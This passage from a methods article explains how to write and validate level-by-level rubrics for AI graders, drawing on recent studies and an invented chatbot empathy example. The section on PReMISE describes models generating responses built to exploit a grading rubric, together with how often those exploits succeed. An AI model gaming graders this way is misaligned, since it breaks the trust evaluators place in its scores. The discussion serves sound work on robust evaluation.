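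In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found another case in which models agreed with each other more than with people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored 150 items from six benchmarks. The study measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which resembles an ordinary correlation but also falls when one rater scores consistently higher than another. For answers to questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.88 among the students and 0.82 among the models, but 0.57 between the two groups' average scores. The students may not always have been right, since these answers are hard to judge without a reference.

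A single reliability figure for several tasks can hide such problems. Across all 150 items, reliability among the models was 0.94, but on news summaries alone it was 0.57. The full set also included tasks with clearer answers, such as judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, and the models' close agreement on those raised the overall figure.

### The middle level

Developers of anchored scales had trouble finding examples for the middle of the scale, and AI graders seem to have trouble there too. Sharma and colleagues had GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro check research reports against criteria written by experts. The models could mark each criterion as satisfied, partially satisfied or not satisfied. A second version counted "partially satisfied" as "not satisfied".

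The average F1 across the categories was between 0.53 and 0.57 with three grades, and between 0.72 and 0.76 with two. Sharma and colleagues concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

However, merging two categories can raise F1 even if the grader changes none of its verdicts. In this invented example, people and an AI grader each judge 100 criteria.

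| | Grader: satisfied | Grader: partly | Grader: not |
|---|---|---|---|
| People: satisfied | 42 | 6 | 2 |
| People: partly | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| People: not | 2 | 7 | 21 |

F1 is 0.84 for "satisfied", 0.35 for "partly" and 0.70 for "not", for an average of 0.63. If "partly" counts as "not", the 14 disagreements between those two categories disappear. F1 is then 0.84 for both remaining categories, so the average rises by 0.21.

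Guessing also earns a higher score when there are fewer grades. If the grades are equally common, a grader that chooses at random gets an average F1 of about 0.33 with three grades and 0.50 with two.

For the same verdicts, quadratic weighted kappa falls from 0.72 with three grades to 0.68 with two, the opposite of the F1 result. Unlike F1, it corrects for chance agreement and penalizes near misses less than large errors. The 20-point difference that Sharma and colleagues found therefore doesn't show that a middle grade is a mistake.

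Removing the middle grade also changes what the scores mean. The best of the three research systems satisfied 67.7% of the weighted criteria when partial success earned half credit, and 61.5% when it earned nothing. The three systems ranked in the same order either way.

*Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides more specific evidence about the middle level. It tests how AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, act when two values conflict. Its scoring method explicitly follows behaviorally anchored rating, and each item describes the observable behavior for a 0, a 1 and a 2.

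To check the grader, three psychologists scored 100 records of agents' actions without seeing its scores. The grader's scores matched theirs exactly on 91.8% of the 1,080 scoring items. In the most common disagreement, the grader gave full credit (a 2) where the psychologists gave partial credit (a 1). The average error was 0.09 points, so most of the roughly 90 disagreements must have been by a single point.

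This apparent leniency may come from a difference in scoring rules. The psychologists had instructions to choose the lower defensible score when in doubt, and a 1 could mean either partial success or unclear evidence. If the grader didn't follow the same rule, it would give more 2s even if it recognized the behavior just as well. Random variation explains little of the pattern, since five runs of the grader gave identical scores on 94.8% of the items.

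Confusion about the dimensions probably explains little of it either. Dong and colleagues also ran a check much like retranslation, in which six psychologists read unlabeled model examples of agents acting on one of two values and assigned each example to a value. The psychologists chose the intended value 93.8% of the time. The scoring items came from the same behaviors as these examples.

The 91.8% can't be compared directly with the F1 values for research reports, because exact agreement can be high when most items are easy. But Dong and colleagues described partial success separately for each item, whereas the research-report grading used the same general label, "partially satisfied", for every criterion. Specific descriptions may make the middle level easier to use, but the tasks differ too much for the two studies to show this.

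### Number ranges, layout and labels

The range of numbers on a scale can also affect AI grades. Li and colleagues had the students and the models score every item on three ranges. The table shows the intraclass correlation between the two groups' averages.

| Material | 0–5 | 0–10 | 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 items | 0.853 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Similarity of two sentences | 0.905 | 0.878 | 0.928 |
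| Toxicity | 0.862 | 0.832 | 0.834 |
| Moral choices | 0.891 | 0.843 | 0.857 |
| News summaries | 0.582 | 0.463 | 0.567 |
| Questions inviting misconceptions | 0.565 | 0.404 | 0.476 |
| Open-ended questions | 0.517 | 0.570 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 range did best overall and on four of the six kinds of material. But raters could give fractions on every range, so this doesn't mean a rubric should have five or six levels. A 3.7 on the 0–5 range is as precise as a 74 out of 100.

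The differences are also small for the amount of data. With 150 items, the 95% interval for the 0.853 is roughly 0.80 to 0.89, which includes the other two overall figures. Comparing the scores item by item would be more precise, because everyone scored the same items. Each kind of material had only 25 items.

Some of the drop on the 0–10 range may come from the students. Among the six men, agreement fell from 0.90 on the 0–5 range to 0.84 on 0–10, while among the six women it stayed at 0.93. The men's agreement with the models fell by 0.09 and the women's by only 0.03. Comparing scales this way changes the human standard along with the AI grades.

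The models' own judgments also shifted between ranges. After Li and colleagues converted all scores to a common scale, agreement between a model's scores on the three ranges averaged 0.95 for toxicity but only 0.74 for open-ended questions. Some of the disagreement is random, because the models ran at a temperature of 1 and would not have repeated every score even on the same range. The confusing range from −3 to 3 in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study is a clearer example of a range affecting scores.

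A rubric's layout can also affect how much graders agree. Before rewriting any clauses, Han and Kim tested the original rubrics laid out as lists of clauses. This layout lowered agreement among the graders by 0.021 on SummEval (interval 0.005 to 0.038) but made almost no difference on USR.

Developers can also change how they present the levels. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) examines the order of the levels, the labels for the scores and the score attached to a reference answer. A grader that relied only on the descriptions would give a reply the same grade whether the hospital listed its levels from 1 to 5 or from 5 to 1, and whether it labeled them with numbers or letters.

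The score on a reference answer is different because it gives the grader information. If the hospital scored an experienced nurse's reply as a 3, but the reply fit the description of a 5, the grader would have to follow either the score or the description.

Negatively worded criteria can lead AI graders to make mistakes. One HealthBench criterion is met only if the response does not ask the user for more information. In a preliminary test with an invented case, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that a response asked follow-up questions and should therefore fail, then recorded the criterion as met. GPT-6 Luna gave the same wrong verdict without an explanation. Haiku's error was visible because its explanation contradicted its verdict, much as contradictory answers on a mixed standard scale reveal careless ratings.

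### Scores bunched at the top

When nearly every response fits the top description, a scale can't show which one is best. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (Park and Han, 2026) gives an example with human graders. Three undergraduates in Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric with 16 criteria to score 30 essays, six written by students and 24 by four language models.

One criterion was whether the essay's register, or level of formality, suited the genre. It had only two anchors, 5 for "appropriate" and 0 for "inappropriate". Of the 72 ratings of essays by language models, 70 were at the maximum. The criterion for spelling and standard usage had anchors at 0, 5 and 10. All 72 of its ratings were at the maximum, because an essay earned full marks if fewer than 1% of its words had errors.

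The register criterion separated the two groups, since the students' essays averaged only 1.39 out of 5, but it gave almost no information about which model wrote better. Agreement between readers is also uninformative when scores bunch this much. If two readers each gave the maximum to 70 of the 72 essays, chosen at random, they would still agree about 95% of the time.

Having only two anchors doesn't always cause bunching. The criterion for natural Korean phrasing also had anchors only at 0 and 5, but the models' essays averaged 2.71 on it, and the readers agreed poorly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.23 for their combined scores. The models' essays probably got top scores for register because they were consistently formal, which was all the criterion required.

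Such criteria can account for much of the difference between total scores. The models' essays averaged 18.35 points more than the students', and 8.19 of those points came from register and spelling. The students did better on creative content. However, the readers had helped write the rubric after learning who wrote an earlier set of essays, and they guessed the author of each new essay while scoring it. Their guesses may have affected the scores.

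An AI grader using the same rubric could not give a formal essay a higher score either. Park and Han do not show whether AI graders bunch their scores more than people do.

### Boundaries that differ from human ones

An AI grader may put responses in the right order but draw the line between a 3 and a 4 in a different place than people do. *RULERS* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) calls this scale misalignment and corrects it after the model finishes grading.

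Their system first turns the rubric into a fixed checklist, with each item scored 0, 1 or 2. The grader has to support its decisions with quotations, and a program checks that these appear in the text. An essay without enough valid quotations can't get a high score. The system then combines the scores for separate traits into one number and converts it to the human scale:

corrected score = F<sub>human</sub><sup>−1</sup>(F<sub>model</sub>(z)).

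Here z is the combined AI score, and F<sub>model</sub>(z) is the share of responses in a sample that the AI scored no higher than z. The inverse function F<sub>human</sub><sup>−1</sup> gives the score at the same position among human scores.

Suppose the hospital's nurses gave 10% of a sample of replies a 1, 20% a 2, 40% a 3, 20% a 4 and 10% a 5, and the AI grader gives higher scores on average.

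| Reply | AI score | Share of sample scoring no higher | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 3.4 | 25% | 2 |
| F | 4.1 | 60% | 3 |
| G | 4.6 | 88% | 4 |
| H | 4.9 | 97% | 5 |

If the pass mark is 4, the correction stops reply F from passing.

In Cronbach's terms, this mainly corrects elevation, the overall level of the scores, but it can't correct the order of the replies. If the grader prefers fluent replies that offer no help, those replies will stay at the top. Kendall's tau would therefore improve little or not at all, while quadratic weighted kappa could rise a good deal.

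The method also treats the human scores as the standard, so it reproduces any leniency in them. The hospital has to choose its sample carefully too. If it matched the distribution of each new batch of AI scores to that of the old human scores, it would be grading on a curve, and a much better chatbot would get the same average as before.

Hong and colleagues tested the whole system with four 2024 models. On one set of English essays, the system's weighted kappa with human scores was 0.68 to 0.73, compared with 0.37 to 0.56 for the best alternative for each model. On essays by learners of English, it was 0.52 to 0.57, compared with 0.33 to 0.37. On summaries, the system's advantage was at most 0.03.

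These gains don't show how much the correction contributed, because Hong and colleagues list a similar correction as a feature of the alternatives too. The checklist, the quotations or the way the system combines trait scores could explain much of the improvement on essays.

### Would an unrepresentative example pull a model's score?

Murphy and Constans found that human ratings moved toward examples that matched atypical moments in a lecture. None of the experiments above tested for this effect in AI graders. Sharma and colleagues found that short examples in the criteria raised the average F1 by one to three points when there were two grades. But examples could improve grading on average and still distort the scores of the few responses they happen to match.

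Murphy and Constans thought the examples in anchored scales affected what people recalled. An AI grader may avoid this problem because it doesn't have to rely on memory, but it might still give extra weight to a passage that closely resembles an example in the rubric.

A direct test could use long conversations between patients and the hospital's chatbot, each with one unusually good moment and one unusually bad one. The grader would score every conversation using four rubrics that have the same level descriptors but different examples.

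| Rubric | Example added |
|---|---|
| Matching good | The good moment from this conversation, as an example of a 5 |
| Matching bad | The bad moment from this conversation, as an example of a 1 |
| Other good | An equally good moment from another conversation, as an example of a 5 |
| Other bad | An equally bad moment from another conversation, as an example of a 1 |

The last two rubrics are necessary because seeing only a good example, or only a bad one, might change how the grader uses the scale even when nothing matches. The bias due to matching is

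(matching good − matching bad) − (other good − other bad).

If the average scores were 3.9, 3.3, 3.7 and 3.5, the bias would be 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 points. If the bias has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across conversations, about 126 conversations would give an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.2 points at the 5% significance level.

The test would be easier to run with a model than with people, who remember a lecture they have already rated. A model can score the same conversation in four separate requests without any memory of the others. Experts could read each conversation in full, without the examples, to set a standard for judging which scores are accurate.

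To help explain any bias, the researchers could reword the examples without changing the behavior they describe. If the bias then disappeared, the grader was probably responding to similar wording. They could also put the rubric before the conversation in some prompts and after it in others, much as Murphy and Constans varied when people read the scale.

A third variation could test whether the bias spreads to other dimensions. Murphy and Pardaffy did not find this spread in people. An example for one dimension could affect scores on the others only if the grader scores them in the same request, because separate prompts for the other dimensions would not contain the example.

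## How should a level-by-level rubric for an AI grader be written and tested?

A developer should draft the levels from real replies and check that people who didn't write the levels can tell them apart. The developer should then keep a description in the prompt only if it brings the AI grader's scores closer to human scores on replies not used for drafting. Agreement among several AI graders can help find unclear wording, but it can't show which version of a rubric is best.

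These steps share one invented example, in which a developer wants to score empathy in a chatbot's replies to distressed users. One user writes, "My dog died on Monday. I keep filling his water bowl, and my sister says he was only a dog."

### Levels or yes-or-no facts

Only some parts of empathy come in degrees. A reader can check whether a reply asks the user a question, gives unrequested advice, or turns to someone else's troubles, so the developer writes a yes-or-no criterion for each. The developer writes a scale with levels for how well the reply shows an understanding of what the user is going through, because that is a matter of degree.

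In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts rate 200 conversations in which one person describes a problem and another offers support. Agreement between experts (weighted kappa) was 0.69 both for encouraging the person to say more and for giving unsolicited advice, but only 0.43 for demonstrating understanding. This suggests that, of the three, demonstrating understanding most needs careful descriptions. The study doesn't show that yes-or-no criteria would do better, because the experts rated all three on five-point scales.

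The study also gives a reason not to split empathy too finely. One of its four sets of questions asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel understood, validated, accepted, cared for and so on. For eight of the nine questions in this set, more than 90% of the variance in the experts' answers could be predicted from their answers to the other questions, so nine such scores contain little more information than one or two.

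### Drafting from real replies

The developer collects 160 messages from distressed users, each with three replies from older chatbots, newer ones and human volunteers. She sets aside 100 of the messages, with their 300 replies, for the final test. Han and Kim divided their material in the same way, keeping everything about each article or conversation in the same part.

The replies need to vary in quality, because agreement on uniformly good replies means little. In an example from *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), two raters each pass 90 of 100 items and agree on 90% of them, but their kappa is only 0.44.

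Reading the replies first also makes the levels more complete. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (2026) warns that a rubric written before anyone has seen students' answers may omit common partly correct approaches. In the empathy example, the developer might not think of replies that only repeat the user's words until she has read a few.

A language model could write the draft instead. Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) tested this in *Learning to Judge* with a procedure called GER-Eval. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, wrote their own criteria for four kinds of text and then scored texts with them. They wrote five to eight criteria for each kind, and many matched those people had used.

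The researchers also had all five models apply criteria that GPT-4o or Llama had written. On conversational replies, agreement between the models (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.73 to 0.81 for Llama's criteria and 0.39 to 0.78 for GPT-4o's. On summaries of biomedical papers, it never exceeded 0.18, even for familiar criteria such as "coherence" and "relevance", so two models can evidently score a quality differently even when they use the same word for it.

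These results suggest that a model can write a usable first draft of a rubric for conversation, but they don't show that scores based on that draft would match human scores. The study's main correlations with human scores came from rubrics that people had written, and were about 0.8 for conversational replies and 0.3 or less for the biomedical summaries.

### Can other people tell the levels apart?

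The developer's first draft describes five levels of understanding. Ten people who did not help write it sort 20 replies from least to most understanding, without seeing any descriptions. They then get the five descriptions in random order, without numbers, and match each reply to one. The matching step adapts retranslation, in which new judges assign examples to dimensions. Here, they assign replies to the levels of a single dimension.

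The writers chose four replies to fit each level, so each row of the table contains 40 placements.

| Intended level | Description in the draft | Placed at 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores or belittles the user's feelings | 36 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Mentions the feelings but moves on at once | 3 | 30 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | Acknowledges the feelings | 0 | 5 | 18 | 16 | 1 |
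| 4 | Shows an understanding of the feelings | 0 | 1 | 17 | 19 | 3 |
| 5 | Expresses sympathy, for example with "I'm so sorry to hear that", and offers support | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 37 |

People could not tell levels 3 and 4 apart. When they rated a reply from either level as a 3 or a 4, they chose the intended level 37 times out of 70, hardly better than chance. The developer can merge the two levels, or describe a difference that a reader could see in the reply and repeat the check with new people.

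After merging, 70 of the 80 placements for these replies are correct. The reason to merge the levels is that people couldn't use the distinction between them. The improvement doesn't justify the merger, because agreement always becomes easier with fewer levels.

Several language models should do the same matching, each in a separate request, and the developer should count their answers separately. If the models distinguish 3 from 4 almost perfectly, they may be relying on something unrelated to understanding, such as length. If people can't see the difference, the developer can't explain why one reply got a 3 and another a 4.

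### How a stock phrase earns the top score

Level 5 has the worst description in the draft, even though it did best in the matching check. The table shows how the draft and a repaired version would score four replies to the user whose dog died.

| Reply | Draft (1–5) | Repaired (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| "At least he had a long life. You could always get another dog." | 1 | 1 |
| "I'm so sorry to hear that. Your feelings are valid, and I'm here for you if you need support." | 5 | 2 |
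| "Losing a dog is hard, and the first week is often the worst." | 3 or 4 | 3 |
| "You filled that bowl every day for years, so of course you still reach for it. It must be lonely to hear that he was only a dog." | 4 | 4 |

The second reply would suit a lost job or a failed exam just as well. It gets a 5 because it contains the phrase from the description and an offer of support. The last reply contains neither, so it gets a 4, even though it is the only one that addresses what this user finds hard.

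The matching check couldn't reveal the problem, because a stock phrase is very easy to match. But the problem could be seen in the earlier sorting, where the ten people put most of the formulaic replies in the lower half before they had seen the descriptions.

The repaired scale has four levels.

| Score | Repaired description |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores, disputes or belittles what the user feels |
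| 2 | Offers only general sympathy that would fit almost any bad news |
| 3 | Refers to what happened, but not to what this user finds hard about it |
| 4 | Shows an understanding of what this user finds hard, using details from the message |

The developer adds two rules. A stock phrase of sympathy does not change the score, and a reply that repeats the user's words without showing what they mean to the user gets at most a 3. Because the wording is new, she repeats the sorting and matching with other people and other replies.

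*PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026) automated repairs like these. A language model rewrote criteria using a fixed list of edits, such as adding a clause on what not to reward, capping the score or replacing an abstract term with something observable. A rewritten criterion could have at most 150 words and two clauses against gaming, which keeps a rubric from growing each time someone finds a loophole.

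To test the repairs, one model wrote 500 responses per criterion, each meant to score well while violating the criterion's intent. A second model scored them, and a third decided whether the high-scoring ones were exploits. The share of attempts that succeeded fell from 46.4% to 36.0%, while agreement among three graders barely changed (alpha was 0.531 before the repairs and 0.519 after).

More than a third of the attacks still worked. Both percentages are rough because human annotators confirmed only 72.7% of the exploits the third model reported. The repairs also didn't help graders predict which of two ordinary responses people preferred. Graders were right 65.0% of the time before the repairs and 64.9% after. A rubric therefore needs separate tests for whether it can be exploited and whether it matches human judgment on ordinary responses.

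The developer of the empathy rubric can run a small version of the attack. She asks a model to write 50 replies meant to score a 4 without showing any understanding, then reads the ones the grader gives a 4.

### Testing four versions of the rubric

The developer now tests whether the descriptions improve the grades. Three counselors practice on the replies used for drafting, then use the full rubric to score the 300 replies she set aside. Trained people are worth the expense, since Kumar and colleagues found that crowdworkers agreed with experts less closely than Gemini 2.5 Pro did.

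Because the counselors use the full rubric, the test measures how much of the rubric the AI grader needs to apply their standard. It can't show that the standard is right, though the sorting by people who hadn't read the rubric provides some evidence about that.

The AI grader scores every reply with four versions of the prompt, which all use the same range and output format.

- Name only: "Understanding of the user, 1 to 4."
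- Endpoints: the name, the two extra rules, and descriptions of 1 and 4.
- Full rubric: the same, with descriptions of 2 and 3 as well.
- Full rubric with exemplars: the same, with one scored reply for each level, taken from the drafting set.

Two graders from other companies also score everything, so that the developer can measure agreement among graders. The results below are invented. Kappa is the quadratic weighted kappa between the main grader and the counselors, and mean error is the main grader's average score minus theirs. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

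| Version | Alpha among the three graders | Kappa with the counselors | Mean error in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name only | 0.85 | 0.52 (0.43 to 0.60) | 0.55 (0.44 to 0.66) |
| Endpoints | 0.79 | 0.66 (0.59 to 0.73) | 0.30 (0.20 to 0.40) |
| Full rubric | 0.78 | 0.72 (0.66 to 0.78) | 0.10 (0.01 to 0.19) |
| Full rubric with exemplars | 0.83 | 0.73 (0.67 to 0.79) | 0.08 (−0.01 to 0.17) |

The kappa intervals for the endpoint version and the full rubric overlap, but one version could still be better. Both graded the same replies, so the developer should calculate an interval for the difference in kappa. Han and Kim used a suitable method, the paired cluster bootstrap. A program draws 100 messages at random from the 100 in the test, allowing repeats, and keeps all the replies to each. It calculates kappa for both versions on this sample, takes the difference, and repeats this 10,000 times.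 The interval spans the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose the developer decided before the test that a longer prompt would have to raise kappa by at least 0.03. The full rubric's kappa is 0.06 higher than the endpoint version's (interval 0.02 to 0.10), and exemplars add another 0.01 (interval −0.02 to 0.04). She keeps the full rubric without exemplars. The second interval still allows a gain of 0.03, so she could test exemplars again on more replies if the longer prompt costs little.

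The middle descriptions matter in this example because the counselors' standard is unusual. Yamauchi and colleagues found that describing only the lowest and highest scores worked about as well as describing all five, but here those two descriptions wouldn't specify that general sympathy deserves a 2. If 60 of the 300 replies are formulaic, and the name-only version scores them 1.5 points too high on average, they contribute 1.5 × 60/300 = 0.30 points to its mean error of 0.55, so the developer should report errors for formulaic replies separately.

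If she had chosen the version on which the graders agreed most, she would have picked the name-only one, which is the least accurate. Without descriptions, all three graders reward the same warm phrases, so they agree closely and make the same mistake. In Han and Kim's experiment on news summaries, greater consensus also brought no detectable gain in agreement with people.

A developer who only needs to rank replies should also compare the versions on Kendall's tau. *LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* recommends reporting measures of both error and rank order instead of relying on Pearson's correlation.

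Adding scored examples to a grading prompt can correct some scores and introduce errors in others. Rao and Callison-Burch added five to a prompt for grading chemistry answers, chosen to balance passes and fails. Accuracy on 819 yes-or-no decisions rose from 78.0% to 80.7%, with 54 decisions corrected and 32 new mistakes. Many of the decisions concerned the same student's answer, so the evidence for a gain is weaker than it would be from 819 independent decisions.

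The developer should also count how often the grader fails to give a usable score. In *Fig* (2026), which tests the behavior of AI agents in games, a judge with a generic rubric was right on 49 of 57 cases and a judge with a bespoke rubric was right on 44. But the bespoke judge gave no usable answer in eight cases, and the generic judge in one. On the 49 cases that both answered, the bespoke judge was right 44 times and the generic judge 43. A developer who saw only the first comparison might rewrite the bespoke rubric without realizing that its lower score came from missing answers.

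If the test leads to another revision, the 300 replies are no longer a fresh test. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of chatbots that teachers set up, revised the score descriptions for criteria on which human and AI ratings agreed poorly. Weighted kappa then rose from 0.806 to 0.883, and exact agreement from 76.7% to 82.8%. A gain like this can come from clearer wording or from fitting the rubric to particular disagreements, and only a test on replies that did not guide the revision can show which.

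### Finding bad criteria from the graders' answers

Human scores are expensive, so several recent tools look for bad criteria in the AI graders' own answers. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *CalibratedRubric*, estimate how consistently graders can apply each criterion:

measurability = (1 + number of responses on which all graders agree) / (2 + number of responses).

In the strictest version they tested, a criterion stays only if the result is at least 0.80. The method replaces an older rule that kept a criterion only if all graders agreed on every response. Chen and colleagues show that the older rule also discards good criteria. If three graders each independently make mistakes 5% of the time, a perfectly clear criterion has only about a 10% chance of passing a test on 15 responses.

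On a set of legal tasks, removing the less measurable criteria raised kappa between the graders' majority verdict and human labels from 0.604 to 0.743. Removing criteria doesn't change the graders' verdicts, so kappa rose because the graders and people disagreed more often on the removed criteria, not because the graders became more accurate. On two sets of financial tasks, kappa rose to about 0.97, but language models produced the reference labels there.

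Measurability also poorly predicted which legal criteria matched human judgment, with a correlation of 0.127. The graders were still too lenient, marking 56% to 63% of the criteria as satisfied, while people marked 47%. The method needs at least three graders, because with two it only measures whether they agreed.

The filter could remove the wrong criterion in the empathy example. Suppose the developer replaces the scale with yes-or-no criteria and three graders check 20 replies.

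| Criterion | Replies on which all three graders agree | Measurability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains an expression of sympathy | 20 | 21/22 = 0.95 | kept |
| Responds to what this user finds hard | 15 | 16/22 = 0.73 | dropped |

The dropped criterion is harder to apply, but it is the one the developer cares about. When the value is low, she should read the disputed replies and clarify the wording before she considers removing the criterion.

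A second stage of *CalibratedRubric* would partly correct this, because it favors criteria that distinguish between systems. The information from a yes-or-no criterion is proportional to P(1 − P), where P is the chance that a system of a given quality satisfies it. If nearly every reply expresses sympathy, so that P is 0.95, the product is about 0.05, compared with 0.25 when P is 0.5. On one set of financial tasks, 49 criteria chosen this way ranked the systems about as well as 131 chosen at random. *From Structure to Validity* (2026) also considers both agreement and how well a criterion separates responses, but it uses only two graders and six responses for each check, so it can expose only fairly obvious faults.

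However, a criterion can be easy to apply and separate responses well without measuring quality. Roy and colleagues give the example of length, which differs between many pairs of responses, but people prefer the longer one only about half the time. They therefore kept only criteria on which the response people preferred scored higher often enough. On pairs not used to choose the criteria, graders using the remaining ones predicted the human preference 68.6% of the time, up from 65.0%.

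Alpha among the graders fell from 0.531 to 0.499 at the same time, so a developer who chose between the rubrics by agreement would have kept the worse one. Roy and colleagues also tested rubrics from five other methods. The one with the lowest alpha, 0.319, led to the most accurate predictions, at 68.7%, though most of the methods differed little in accuracy.

Human preferences are a better guide than agreement among graders, but they have limits. With the smallest of the three graders, Roy and colleagues' improved rubric did worse than no rubric at all. People may also prefer a reply for reasons unrelated to empathy, such as useful advice, so for the empathy rubric, the developer should ask people which of two replies shows more understanding of the user, not which one they like better.
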